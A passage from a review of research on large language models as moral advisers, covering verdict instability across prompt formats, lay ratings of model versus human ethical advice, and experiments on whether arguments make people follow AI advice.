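After the second ending, the adviser might add that insisting he did nothing wrong won't reassure her. That affects what he should do next, but not whether he should have questioned her. An adviser who called him paternalistic after both endings would also be consistent.

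Apart from examples like this, the study offers little evidence about reasons. The researchers counted how often the explanations used confident words such as "clearly" and tentative ones such as "perhaps". Third-person narration shifted the balance towards confidence by 0.08 words per 100, or about one word in every twelve 100-word explanations, which readers would hardly notice. The researchers conclude that the explanations are rationalisations of the verdict, because the moral vocabulary and confidence in them shift when the protocol changes. But the verdict often changes with the protocol too, and a faithful explanation would then have to change with it.

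### How much depends on the instructions

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the protocol matters more than anything else they varied, but their comparison exaggerates the difference. They tested the protocols on a sample with equal numbers of four verdicts, whereas in the full set more than half of the verdicts blamed the other party, and those verdicts were by far the most stable. Each model's protocol figures in the table also come from only 100 posts, so they could easily be off by eight or ten points.

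Another problem with the free-advice figures is that they depend on a classifier that sorted each reply into one of the five verdicts. In a check on 59 replies, it agreed with the two human annotators only 48% and 56% of the time. It labelled 40% of those replies as containing no verdict, compared with 15 to 19% for the humans. It was much more reliable at judging whether a reply blamed the narrator. The share of verdicts that blamed the narrator alone was therefore probably lower when models replied freely (9%) than when they gave a verdict first (38%), though the exact size of the difference is uncertain. People who ask a chatbot for advice seldom supply a list of verdicts, so the 9% is closer to what they would experience.

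Oh and Demberg reported in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that models' answers were highly sensitive even to renaming two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". A model's results on a benchmark that uses only one format may therefore partly reflect that format.

### Early commitment in the thinking traces

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found little sign that thinking before answering makes models less dependent on such details. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict under all three structured protocols in 69.2% of cases with thinking on and 67.8% with it off. DeepSeek R1 did so in 61.3%, compared with 58.6% for DeepSeek V3. OpenAI's o3-mini was much more consistent than GPT-4.1 (78.4% compared with 58.9%), but those two models differ in more than the thinking step.

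Gemini 2.5 Flash then labelled 9,819 thinking traces for early commitment, which means taking a side in the first third of the analysis, before considering both parties fairly. It also labelled them for strong checks, where the model that wrote the trace reconsiders its view in a way that could have changed the verdict.

| Model | Early commitment | Strong check |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 51.2% | 50.0% |
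| DeepSeek R1 | 55.1% | 21.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 68.4% | 14.0% |
| All | 58.3% | 28.4% |

Gemini's labels for early commitment matched human labels in 87% of 99 traces. QwQ often wrote "but wait" and went through the alternatives again without reaching a consistent conclusion, so a long trace can give a false impression of careful thought.

Early commitment isn't always a fault, since in some disputes one party is plainly to blame. The researchers also don't report whether traces that committed early led to less stable verdicts. They do report that verdicts were less stable where models checked their reasoning more, but this probably reflects the difficulty of the cases. When one model checked its reasoning on a dilemma, the others usually did as well. (How common checking was overall is unclear, because the paper puts it at 45.8% of traces in one place and 85.6% in another.)

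### Finding what matters in a noisy story

People who post their dilemmas on Reddit want a judgment, so they tend to point out what matters. Kilov and colleagues tested what happens when a story doesn't point this out. Six models and a group of lay people answered 12 published scenarios in one experiment and 12 new ones in another. The new scenarios were adapted from everyday narratives, and GPT-4o had removed the morally loaded language. Professional philosophers also answered the new scenarios. In each experiment, nearly 600 online workers compared the answers in pairs on five dimensions. The table applies each dimension to the expense claim and lists the models that differed significantly from the lay people.

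| Dimension | For the expense claim | Published scenarios | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying features | Which facts matter? | GPT-4o, o1, DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet better | Claude, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek worse |
| Weighing them | How much does each count? | GPT-4o, o1 and Claude better | Claude and Gemini worse |
| Giving reasons | Why does each matter? | GPT-4o better | No difference |
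| Reaching a judgment | What should she do? | Llama 3.3 better | No difference |
| Finding gaps | What else should she find out? | DeepSeek, Llama, GPT-4o and Gemini better | Gemini better |

The differences are modest. On identifying features, Claude's answer would beat the lay answer in an estimated 53% of comparisons on the published scenarios and 41% on the new ones. GPT-4o had the largest lead on the published scenarios, equivalent to winning 58% of comparisons, but was level with lay people on the new ones.

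The lay answers were also better than a typical person's, because several people answered each scenario and the researchers picked the best response, partly for how persuasive its justifications were. If the people who answered the new scenarios happened to write better, every model would look worse even if the noise had no effect. The philosophers did no better than the lay people on any dimension. Either their training didn't help with these cases or the online workers didn't recognise the difference. In the second case, the results would measure perceived quality more than soundness.

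The experiment doesn't compare the same scenario with and without distracting material, so the change in ranking could also come from the choice of scenarios. This is a reason to give more weight to Lazar's later and larger test, in which such material hardly mattered.

### Emotional distractions

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, did keep the scenario fixed. They put short, unrelated stories in front of it, such as an account of a pleasant picnic or a foul smell, followed by the word "Later". The full set had 30 stories and 30 images, divided equally into positive, neutral and negative. In the main test, the model chose between an action that followed a common moral rule and one that broke it, and the researchers calculated:

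probability of the moral action = p(follow) / (p(follow) + p(break))

Negative stories lowered this probability by more than 30 percentage points on average in only one model, the very small Llama-3.2-3B, where the drop was this large even in easy cases such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. Positive and neutral stories also lowered Llama's score, and no model scored much more than 10 points lower with negative stories than with neutral ones. Most of Llama's drop therefore seems to come from unrelated text in the prompt, whatever its mood.

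The other models were Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B, which are also small, and GPT-4.1. Negative stories had no significant effect on GPT-4.1 in the harder dilemmas or when it judged other people's conduct. Images had much weaker effects than text on the two models given them, at most about 1.6 points. The headline figure is therefore a poor guide to the large chatbots that most people use, and Shaw and colleagues tested no successor to GPT-4.1.

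It is unclear how much of the difference between models is due to size. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) tested seven models by changing the emotion a narrator expressed, and found that smaller models shifted more than larger ones. But Shaw and colleagues found that in some model families the larger model was more sensitive.

Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably help, and it made Gemma and Llama more sensitive to it. Turning on reasoning reduced the effect but didn't remove it. One Qwen3-4B trace included speculation that an earlier experience with a messy roommate might have put the user in a bad mood. This was a prediction of what such a person would do, but the question was what the person should do. The mistake would not have shown up in the main test, which allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer.

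### The same question asked again

Some inconsistency appears even when the wording stays the same. In *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, Oliver, Crawley and colleagues (2026) gave six chatbots (GPT-4, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 3, Mistral and Claude) 90 short descriptions of wrongdoing in five rounds, changing only the order. The chatbots rated how wrong each act was and gave a one-sentence reason. The reliability of the ratings, where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.51 for Gemini to 0.77 for GPT-4.

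The paper's test-retest reliability figures are for the ratings, although according to its summary it measured the reliability of the explanations. For the explanations, a classifier checked whether each reason appealed to the moral foundation its vignette was written to test, such as care or loyalty. Between 62% and 76% did, depending on the chatbot. (The paper also gives 88% for all the explanations together, which is incompatible with those figures.) These percentages don't measure reliability, since a chatbot could score well with reasons that changed between rounds, or badly by repeating the same unexpected reason five times. The researchers have published the responses, so someone could still check how often the reasons stayed the same.

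*Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports a small comparison of two OpenAI models, in which the reasoning model o1-mini answered more consistently than GPT-4o on one dilemma and less consistently on another. The author asked each model 1,000 times whether to pull the lever in the trolley problem. o1-mini said yes 99.2% of the time, while GPT-4o said yes 41.5% of the time, said no 30.7% of the time, and usually avoided a clear answer otherwise. When asked whether to push a man off a footbridge, GPT-4o said no 89% of the time, while o1-mini said yes in 40.1% of its replies, said no in 19.4%, and refused to answer in 33.1%.

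### Whether people are any steadier

A model's inconsistency would matter less if the friends a user might otherwise ask were just as inconsistent. Shaw and colleagues cite experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and lawnmower noise made them less helpful, although critics dispute the validity of such experiments. According to *A moral Turing test*, people are more willing to sacrifice one person to save several when the act is impersonal, and two old GPT-3.5 models showed the same pattern. This isn't clearly an error in either people or models, because pushing someone to their death may be morally different from pulling a lever that kills them.

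Better evidence comes from *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025), which compared models with people on the same dilemmas. The models were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, according to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. In the first study, with 285 people representative of the United States, both people and models favoured doing nothing over acting, the models more strongly. The second study, with 474 people, found a bias that people didn't share. Most models tended to answer "no" however the researchers worded the question. Such a model might tell the employee not to report the claim, but also answer "no" if she asked whether to leave it unreported. A third study, with 491 people, found both biases again in everyday dilemmas. GPT-4o was an exception to the "no" bias, according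 to the paper's preprint.

So on this one kind of rewording, people were more consistent than most of the models. There is no such comparison for the other kinds, because Van Nuenen and Sachdeva didn't show people their rewritten posts and Shaw and colleagues didn't test their distractors on people. Many readers might also judge the man with the tea more harshly after he insisted that he had done nothing wrong.

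Matching people may also be the wrong target. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes testing whether a model's judgments meet certain structural conditions, without using people as the baseline. For someone seeking advice, a model's inconsistency can be harmful even if it is no worse than a friend's. The employee usually sees the reply to only one version of her story, and its reasons may seem convincing whatever the verdict. If she asks several friends, their biases may partly cancel out, but a model that leans towards "no" will push everyone who uses the same wording in the same direction.

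## How lay readers rate justifications by models and by humans

To study how convincing a model's reasons seem, several teams have had people rate moral answers from models and humans, usually without saying who wrote which. The ratings measure perceived quality, though some news reports have presented them as proof that models reason better than people.

### GPT-3.5 and other people

The oldest models in these studies are davinci-002 and davinci-003, two versions of GPT-3.5 from 2022. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2024), in *The Moral Turing Test*, had both models and 30 people answer 60 dilemmas with a yes or no and a short justification. The dilemmas were non-moral (such as whether to wait for a promotion before buying a computer), impersonal (such as diverting a runaway trolley) or personal (such as pushing someone off a footbridge). Another 153 people then read about 45 answers each,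 guessed whether a person or an AI had written them, and said whether they agreed with the verdict and with the justification. They knew some answers came from an AI, and they earned five cents for each correct guess.

Readers correctly guessed the source of the answers 64% of the time for the set with davinci-002 and 71% for the set with davinci-003. They agreed more with the human answers on non-moral choices (Cohen's d = 0.58, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large) and more with the models' answers on personal dilemmas (d = 0.49). The August 2026 version of *A moral Turing test* reports that only davinci-003 had a significant lead over humans on personal dilemmas (d = 0.67, compared with 0.31 for davinci-002).

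That lead may have little to do with the justifications, because the agreement score averages the answers about the verdict and the justification. In personal dilemmas, davinci-003 was less willing than the human writers to sacrifice one person for several, and readers tended to disagree with answers that contained words such as "lives" and "save". A reader who thinks it wrong to push the man will agree with "no" whoever wrote it. (The 2024 preprint describes the models as more utilitarian than people in these dilemmas, which the published version contradicts.)

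### GPT-4 against students and a columnist

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 and 68 undergraduates on an introductory philosophy course to explain why ten acts, such as robbing a man at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, were or weren't wrong. For each act, they paired GPT-4's first answer with the student answer that their own raters had scored highest. They then asked 286 American adults from a representative sample (the abstract gives 299) ten questions about each pair, such as which writer was more trustworthy. The readers weren't told that a model had written any of the answers, and only seven guessed.

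GPT-4 did significantly better on seven of the ten questions. Its lead was largest for intelligence, where the average reader chose its answer in three more pairs than the student's. The lead was 2.4 pairs for rationality, 2.1 for agreement, 1.5 for trustworthiness, and just over one for virtue, fairness and being the better person. The two did not differ significantly in compassion, emotion or bias. The paper describes the overall effect as large (r = 0.64), but this statistic mainly reflects how consistently readers favoured GPT-4, and the median reader favoured it by a modest 1.4 pairs out of ten.

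When Aharoni and colleagues told readers that a chatbot had written one answer in each pair, the readers correctly identified the chatbot's answer about 71% of the time. The researchers suggest that readers may have recognized it by its higher quality. When asked afterwards how the answers differed, 70% of readers mentioned word choice and 70% mentioned length.

*Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?* (Terwiesch and Meincke, 2023) compared GPT-4's advice with that of a professional columnist, who is harder to match than a student. The study used 20 letters from the New York Times column The Ethicist, in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' questions. The letters appeared after OpenAI had finished training the version of GPT-4 used in the study. Some raters saw one reply at a time and scored its usefulness from 1 to 7, while others saw both replies and chose the more useful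 one. The researchers didn't tell the raters who had written the replies.

| Raters | Appiah's mean score | GPT-4's mean score | Choices for GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 online participants | 5.05 | 5.06 | 60% of 517 |
| 90 MBA students | 4.27 | 4.21 | 51% of 263 |
| 18 academics and clergy | 4.94 | 4.92 | 55% of 110 |

Only the online participants' preference for GPT-4 was statistically significant. They chose GPT-4's advice more often than the human advice, but their scores for the two were tied. The peer-reviewed version, *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026), lists 69 students and 17 responding experts. It reports an overall difference in usefulness of 0.11 points in GPT-4's favour (95% confidence interval −0.26 to 0.48).

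### GPT-4o and GPT-5

*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies. In the first, readers found a GPT model's explanations more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than those of a sample of Americans, and agreed with its judgments more often. The differences were small, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*. In the second, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from GPT-4o and from Appiah's column. GPT-4o scored slightly higher for being moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, and the two were level on nuance. Meincke and colleagues note that GPT-4o's training data may include some of these columns, so the model could have seen Appiah's replies.

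GPT-5 has not faced a human writer in a comparable study, but Georgiou (2025), in *Capabilities of GPT-5 across critical domains*, compared it with GPT-4. Fourteen linguists rated one text from each model on six criteria, using a five-point scale. They knew that ChatGPT had written both texts, but not which version. GPT-5 scored 0.7 to 0.9 points higher for avoiding bias, respectfulness, fairness, minimising harm and ethical awareness, and the two were level on transparency. (The paper cites a coefficient of 0.93 for GPT-5's overall advantage, but that is the difference on the first criterion. The average over all six is 0.67.)

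In the part of the study that Georgiou calls "ethical reasoning", the prompt asked why people consider some languages more beautiful or more logical than others. A good answer needs knowledge of linguistics and a tactful tone, but it doesn't have to resolve a dilemma or reach a moral verdict. The study used only one text per model, so the gap could also come from the particular texts, since either model might have written a better or worse one on another attempt. The paper doesn't report the length of the texts.

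No one seems to have published lay ratings of moral justifications written by models released in 2026. The two papers from that year tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

### Why the results don't form a trend

Arranged by model, the results look like steady progress:

| Model | Compared with | Raters | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Online participants | 153 online participants | Agreement | Depended on the kind of dilemma |
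| GPT-4 | Selected answers by students | 286 American adults | Ten qualities of the answer or writer | Ahead on seven |
| GPT-4 | Appiah | Online participants, MBA students and experts | Usefulness | Level in scores, ahead in laypeople's choices |
| GPT-4o | Appiah | 900 people | Morality, trustworthiness, thoughtfulness, correctness and nuance | Slightly ahead on four, level on nuance |
| GPT-5 | GPT-4 | 14 linguists | Six criteria such as fairness and respectfulness | Ahead on five |

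But the studies differed in their comparison texts, raters and questions as well as in the model. If Aharoni and colleagues had compared GPT-4 with Appiah, or if GPT-4o had been compared with students, the order might have been different.

Appiah is the only person whose advice was compared with a model's in two studies. GPT-4 tied with him on usefulness, and GPT-4o scored slightly higher than he did on other measures. The newer model's advice may have been better, or the later study, with 900 raters, may have detected an advantage that GPT-4 already had. The earlier scores are compatible with a lead for GPT-4 of up to d = 0.30. The studies also used different dilemmas, and GPT-4 was instructed to write like Appiah.

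Preferences can also vary between samples when the model stays the same. Meincke and colleagues ran a later experiment with GPT-4 and the same 20 dilemmas, in which 212 online participants who didn't know the sources chose GPT-4's advice 54% of the time. In the first sample, the figure was about 60%. A six-point difference between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in two separate studies would therefore be weak evidence of improvement. To measure a trend, researchers would need to show the same readers successive models' answers to the same unpublished dilemmas.

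### Better reasons or better prose

Dillion and colleagues interpret their ratings as evidence about moral expertise. Scientific American reports that their preprint claims models have "in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning". The preprint's title also claimed that GPT-4o outperformed the ethicist, but the published title claims only that a model rivals him in "perceived" expertise. In Scientific American's *Should we take moral advice from AIs?*, the computer scientist Thilo Hagendorff says that models reason about morality far better than the average person. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is more cautious about such tests because the questions sent to The Ethicist are so difficult.

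Sceptics think that readers rate models' justifications highly because of their style. A published reply to Aharoni and colleagues makes this claim in its title, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025). *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* (2026) suggests that sophisticated language may make models seem more intelligent in such tests.

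The answers about the armed robbery show why the two explanations are hard to separate. The student wrote that the robber hurt an innocent, hard-working man to feed his addiction. GPT-4 wrote that he violated the victim's "right to safety and personal autonomy" and that spending the money on drugs would perpetuate a cycle of addiction. Both answers condemn the harm to the victim and the purpose of the robbery. GPT-4's answer is more formal, but the content also differs, since GPT-4 adds the victim's right as a reason and the student invented the detail that the victim was hard-working. A reader could prefer GPT-4's answer for its content, its vocabulary or both.

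GPT-4's answers were also longer, averaging 405 characters against the students' 324, even though the researchers had capped their length. The researchers had corrected the grammar of both sets and removed phrases such as "In my opinion", but otherwise did not change the tone. Formal prose would raise ratings of intelligence and rationality most and compassion least, so the pattern of ratings fits the sceptics' explanation fairly well, though better arguments could also produce it.

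Garcia and colleagues tested part of the sceptics' explanation. They had GPT-3.5 shorten davinci-002's answers and add typos until the answers matched the human ones in both respects, then showed the edited versions to 77 new readers. Readers' accuracy in guessing the source fell below 60%, but the difference in how much they agreed with human and model answers didn't change significantly. This is only weak evidence against an effect of style. The original davinci-002 answers had no significant lead in the moral dilemmas, so the rewriting had little advantage to remove.

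Terwiesch and Meincke's study has the best control for length and format. They revised the prompt until GPT-4's replies resembled Appiah's, and its replies averaged 323 words to his 343. The online participants still preferred GPT-4's replies, so greater length can't explain their choice. Other differences in the writing might explain it, and Meincke and colleagues accept that their raters judged the advice together with how it was written.

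None of these studies separated the quality of a justification from readers' agreement with its verdict. Aharoni and colleagues asked readers which answer they agreed with more, but didn't check whether readers still rated GPT-4 higher when they agreed with both answers equally. Their data are public, so others could check this. Dillion and colleagues' first study has a similar problem because readers agreed more with the GPT model's judgments. Terwiesch and Meincke didn't ask raters for their own advice before showing them the replies.

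Terwiesch and Meincke suggest that preference training may partly explain GPT-4's high ratings. They add that an average score penalises controversial advice, even though a reply most people dislike may be what one person needs to hear.

### What a usefulness score can miss

One of GPT-4's replies shows how pleasant advice can overlook the facts of a case. A man writes that he receives $25,000 a month from a trust fund but has let his spouse, a doctor, believe for 15 years that he works as a consultant. He asks whether to tell the truth. GPT-4 recommends honesty, partly because the spouse might have chosen to work less had they known about the safety net. But the man's letter says he repeatedly told his spouse there was no need to work, and that the spouse kept working out of love for the job. GPT-4's point still has some force, since a trust fund is more secure than a consultant's income,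 but the reply should have addressed what the letter said about the spouse's choice.

The reply also doesn't address his family's advice to keep quiet or suggest how to explain such a long deception. It ends with "Trust in that love as you navigate this difficult terrain." Raters who only score usefulness may or may not notice these omissions.

Academics and clergy read the same replies as the laypeople and rated GPT-4 and Appiah almost equally, which counts against the idea that only untrained readers value the model's advice. But only six experts scored the replies and eleven chose between them. The confidence interval for the share choosing GPT-4 runs from about 34% to 75%, so experts in general might clearly prefer either writer. The panel also came mainly from the researchers' own networks, and its members judged how useful the replies were, not whether the reasons supported the verdict.

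Laypeople seem to respond to some differences in content. In four of the 20 dilemmas, people who had read GPT-4's advice were less likely to choose GPT-4 than people who had not yet read it. Meincke and colleagues found that in these cases Appiah had told the letter-writer clearly what to do, for example about unattended belongings on a beach, while GPT-4 had been more abstract. This explanation is tentative because they came up with it after seeing the results.

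Other evidence suggests that lay ratings are a poor measure of soundness. Kilov and colleagues' online workers rated philosophers' answers no higher than selected lay answers, and Park and colleagues' readers trusted an explanation only slightly less when it lacked a critical step. A better experiment would vary soundness and style separately. Readers could rate four versions of the expense advice. Two would mention that the evidence is uncertain and say what to do if the friend refuses, and two would omit both points. Each pair would have one version in polished prose and one in plain prose. If polish raised the ratings as much as including those points did, the sceptics would largely be right. Every version could recommend talking to the friend first, which would make it easier to rule out readers' agreement with the advice as the explanation for any difference in ratings.

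### Readers who know the source

Blind ratings can't show that people regard models as moral experts, because readers don't know who wrote the texts. Aharoni and colleagues' participants rated GPT-4's answers above the students', but their average willingness to ask a chatbot for moral advice was only 2.38 out of 5.

Garcia and colleagues found that readers agreed less with answers they believed an AI had written, whether the real author was an AI or a human. The belief may have lowered their agreement, or they may have assumed that answers they disliked came from an AI.

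Meincke and colleagues avoided this problem by deciding at random who would see the source. Their main experiment had 642 online participants:

| What participants saw | Choices for AI |
|---|---|
| Only the dilemma, before any advice | 27.4% |
| Both pieces of advice, with their sources | 46.8% |
| Both pieces of advice, without their sources | 53.7% |

Naming the sources lowered the share for GPT-4 by about seven points, although the advice was the same. Appiah's advice scored 0.28 points higher for usefulness than GPT-4's when participants knew the sources, but 0.11 points lower when they didn't. The 0.11-point difference was small enough to be due to chance.

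The rise from 27.4% to 46.8% is harder to interpret. Meincke and colleagues attribute it to the quality of the advice, but the first group also answered a different question, saying whom they would rather ask, while the second said which advice was more useful. A person might find a chatbot's reply useful and still want to ask a human.

Someone who asks ChatGPT about a friend's expense claim knows that a machine is answering, so the 46.8% figure is closer to her situation than the 53.7% figure. However, she would see only the chatbot's reply, while the participants could compare it with Appiah's.

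## Moral advice with and without an argument

People can think a justification is good and still ignore the advice, or take the advice without considering the reasons, so ratings of moral answers don't show how much the reasons affect readers' decisions. A more direct method is to give some people a verdict with an argument and others the verdict alone, then compare how many in each group adopt it. If the employee would talk to her friend first just because a chatbot recommended it, a sounder justification would do little to change how much she relies on the chatbot.

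### The footbridge experiment

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, compared moral advice with and without an argument, using 1,269 participants in May 2023. Participants read the footbridge dilemma, in which pushing a stranger in front of a trolley would save five people, and then read a piece of advice. The advice recommended pushing or not pushing, came with or without a short argument, and was attributed to ChatGPT or a human moral adviser, which made eight groups. The advice text dated from December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release.

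The same researchers had already reported, in *The moral authority of ChatGPT* (2023), that ChatGPT's moral advice was highly inconsistent but still swayed people who knew it came from a chatbot. The experiment had 767 participants, according to bidt's *ChatGPT and the influence on moral judgement*. About 80% said the advice hadn't influenced them, but Scimex's *Could ChatGPT influence our moral judgements?* reports that the answers they thought they would have given without it still leaned towards the advice they had read. Only 67% thought that other people would be uninfluenced, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT influences users' judgment more than people think*.

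A chatbot has no obvious moral authority, so its influence might have come from the plausible arguments it can produce. The 2025 study tested this by removing the arguments from the advice. The table shows how many participants approved of pushing when the advice was attributed to ChatGPT.

| ChatGPT's advice | With an argument | Without an argument |
|---|---|---|
| Push | 70% | 77% |
| Don't push | 27% | 23% |

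The advice had a large effect. Without an argument, approval was 54 points higher among people advised to push than among people advised not to. With an argument, the gap was 43 points, so advice without an argument was, if anything, more effective. The study had no group without advice, so it can't show how many people changed their minds. But if the advice had had no effect, approval would have differed only by chance between people advised to push and people advised not to.

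The peer-reviewed version, *Justification optional* (2026), reports that arguments made no difference to whether people accepted advice from a moral adviser either. It suggests that advice from any source offers people an easy escape from a dilemma.

### How much the argument could have added

A study can fail to find an effect simply because it is too small. The reported group sizes make it possible to check this. In the ChatGPT groups, 332 people read an argument and 315 didn't. People followed the advice if they approved of pushing when advised to push, or disapproved when advised not to. On that count, about 71.5% followed the advice with an argument and 77% without one, a difference of −5.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is approximately:

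−0.055 ± 1.96 × √(0.715 × 0.285 / 332 + 0.77 × 0.23 / 315) = −0.055 ± 0.067

The argument therefore changed the share of people who followed the advice by between −12 and +1 percentage points, assuming that recommendations for and against pushing were about equally common with and without an argument. Any other split, together with rounding in the published percentages, would raise the upper limit to about 4 points at most. So this argument increased reliance very little, if at all, and it may have made some people less likely to follow the advice.

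An argument might cause the drop by giving readers something to disagree with. Someone who reads that five lives outweigh one may think of the stranger's right not to be used to stop the trolley, whereas a bare instruction to push doesn't invite that objection. The researchers didn't test this explanation, and the drop may be due to chance.

### Higher ratings without more reliance

Participants also rated how plausible the advice was. Among those who followed ChatGPT's advice, the mean rating was 4.31 with an argument and 3.49 without one. The paper reports no test of that difference, but it does test another comparison, where the means were 3.95 with an argument and 3.29 without one (p < 0.001), so the argument probably did make the advice seem more plausible. The followers' ratings are also weaker evidence because people decided whether to follow the advice after reading it, so those who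 followed advice with an argument may have differed from those who followed advice without one.

An argument can raise people's ratings of advice without persuading more of them to follow it. Suppose 100 people have the employee's problem. Seventy-five are unsure and will accept any sensible recommendation because they want the matter settled, while the other 25 have already made up their minds. A good argument could lead all 100 to rate the advice more highly without changing anyone's decision. It would lead more people to follow the advice only if some were close to accepting it and needed a reason.

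### Everyday dilemmas and absurd reasons

The footbridge result comes from one dilemma, one early model and a few lines of argument. Most people can work out for themselves that pushing the stranger would save more lives, so participants who saw only the verdict may have had much the same argument in mind. The researchers excluded people who failed comprehension checks, which left fairly attentive readers. Such readers are the most likely to take an argument into account, so the exclusions probably didn't hide an effect.

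Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, ran a similar test on everyday dilemmas with GPT-4o. In one dilemma, someone has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would fetch $300 online. In the main experiment, 663 people gave their view on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the altruistic one, tried out a chatbot called AdviceAI, and then answered again after it had recommended the selfish option. AdviceAI gave one of three kinds of justification:

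| Justification | Example | Change in participants' views |
|---|---|---|
| Good reasons | The extra $100 could pay for education, and the uncle will probably understand | About 10 points towards the advice |
| No reasons | A neutral summary of the dilemma, of similar length | 7 points towards the advice |
| Absurd reasons | Laptops may become sentient and resent a low price | 7 points away from the advice |

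(The figure for good reasons is a calculation from the published averages.)

The difference between good reasons and no reasons was not statistically significant, and Landes and colleagues conclude that good reasons were no more persuasive than none. This is weaker evidence than the footbridge result, because the published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1 to 7 points for the extra effect of good reasons. At the upper limit, good reasons would have doubled the effect of the advice.

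The "good" reasons were also mediocre. They were reasons for breaking a promise to a relative for $100, and participants in an earlier experiment had rated the quality of the selfish advice at 39 out of 100 and the altruistic advice at 79. The study therefore shows that mediocre reasons add little to a recommendation, but leaves open what sound ones would add. Participants' responses to the absurd reasons show that they did pay some attention to the content. Landes and colleagues think that people check whether the advice seems good enough and go along with it if nothing is obviously wrong.

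The study also found that people's ratings of AdviceAI didn't always match how much its advice changed their views. People rated it most trustworthy when it gave good reasons, less so when it gave none and least when it gave absurd ones, but advice with good reasons and advice with no reasons changed their views by similar amounts. In another experiment, with 490 people, AdviceAI first answered participants' own questions either well or ridiculously. For example, it told one person with idle teammates that interpretive dance and potted plants would help. People who had seen the ridiculous answers said they were much less willing to follow AdviceAI's advice, but its next recommendation changed their views about as much as it did for everyone else.

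Knowing the source also affected trust but not reliance. When 189 people read identical advice attributed to GPT-4o or to a philosopher, they rated the philosopher as more reliable but followed both equally. Lower trust in AI advisers is a common finding. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* also reports it, based on four studies with over 2,600 people. Measuring only trust would not have shown how readily people follow the advice.

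### Counterarguments and conversations

Other recent experiments used much longer arguments and found large effects. None of them included a group that received only the verdict, so they can't show how much of the effect came from the reasons.

In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026), 56 younger and 74 older adults judged two trolley dilemmas. An experimenter then reminded them of their answer and showed them a video of ChatGPT producing arguments for the opposite view from five perspectives. GPT-4o had generated the text in late 2024. The participants read the text aloud and judged again. Of the participants, 32% reversed their judgment in the dilemma about diverting the trolley with a switch, and 37% did in the footbridge dilemma.

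Some of these reversals were probably small changes of mind. The six-point scale was divided between 3 and 4, so a move from "somewhat inappropriate" to "somewhat appropriate" counted as a reversal. Nobody judged the dilemmas twice without a counterargument, so it is unclear how many people would have changed their answer anyway. Participants also read the case against their own view aloud in front of an experimenter, which is more pressure than most users face.

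Older people reversed their decisions more often than younger people, 39% to 23% in the switch dilemma and 41% to 32% in the footbridge dilemma, but the overall age difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Age was also hard to separate from experience, since 84% of the younger group had used a language model before and only 12% of the older group had. General trust in AI didn't predict reversals, but people who had found the decision difficult were more likely to reverse it, which fits the idea that people use advice to avoid hard choices.

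Tamura and colleagues did not include a human arguing the same case for comparison. Wolff's doctoral dissertation compares AI and human advice in a different set of experiments. Advice against people's first choice made them considerably less likely to keep that choice, and AI and human advice had similar effects. People who found the advice helpful were more likely to change their decision.

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) let people argue with a model about moral dilemmas. They instructed one version of GPT-4o to reason from duties (deontology) and another to reason from consequences (utilitarianism). In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed the same dilemmas with one of the two models and judged each one again after discussing it. The discussions averaged about two and a half exchanges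 per dilemma. Two weeks later, the participants judged all the dilemmas again on their own.

From each person's answers, the researchers calculated separate scores for deontological and utilitarian leanings. The difference between the two groups was large straight after the discussions and smaller two weeks later:

| Leaning | After the discussions | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological | d = 0.90 | d = 0.53 |
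| Utilitarian | d = 0.98 | d = 0.73 |

Lyu and colleagues describe the decay as slight and conclude that people had internalised the models' arguments. But the gap in deontological leanings shrank by about two-fifths, and the follow-up used the same 20 dilemmas that people had discussed. Participants may have remembered the verdicts they reached with the model's help without adopting a principle, so new dilemmas would have been a better test.

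A second experiment, with 274 people, came closer to this by asking about 11 policies the models hadn't discussed, such as compulsory organ donation. The duty-based model made people more deontological, and more deontological people were less favourable to the new policies. The utilitarian model had no such indirect effect. The mediation analysis behind these results multiplies the model's effect on moral leanings by the association between those leanings and policy views. People with different leanings may have disagreed about organ donation before the experiment, so the analysis is only indirect evidence that the model changed anyone's view of a policy.

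### When more argument does persuade

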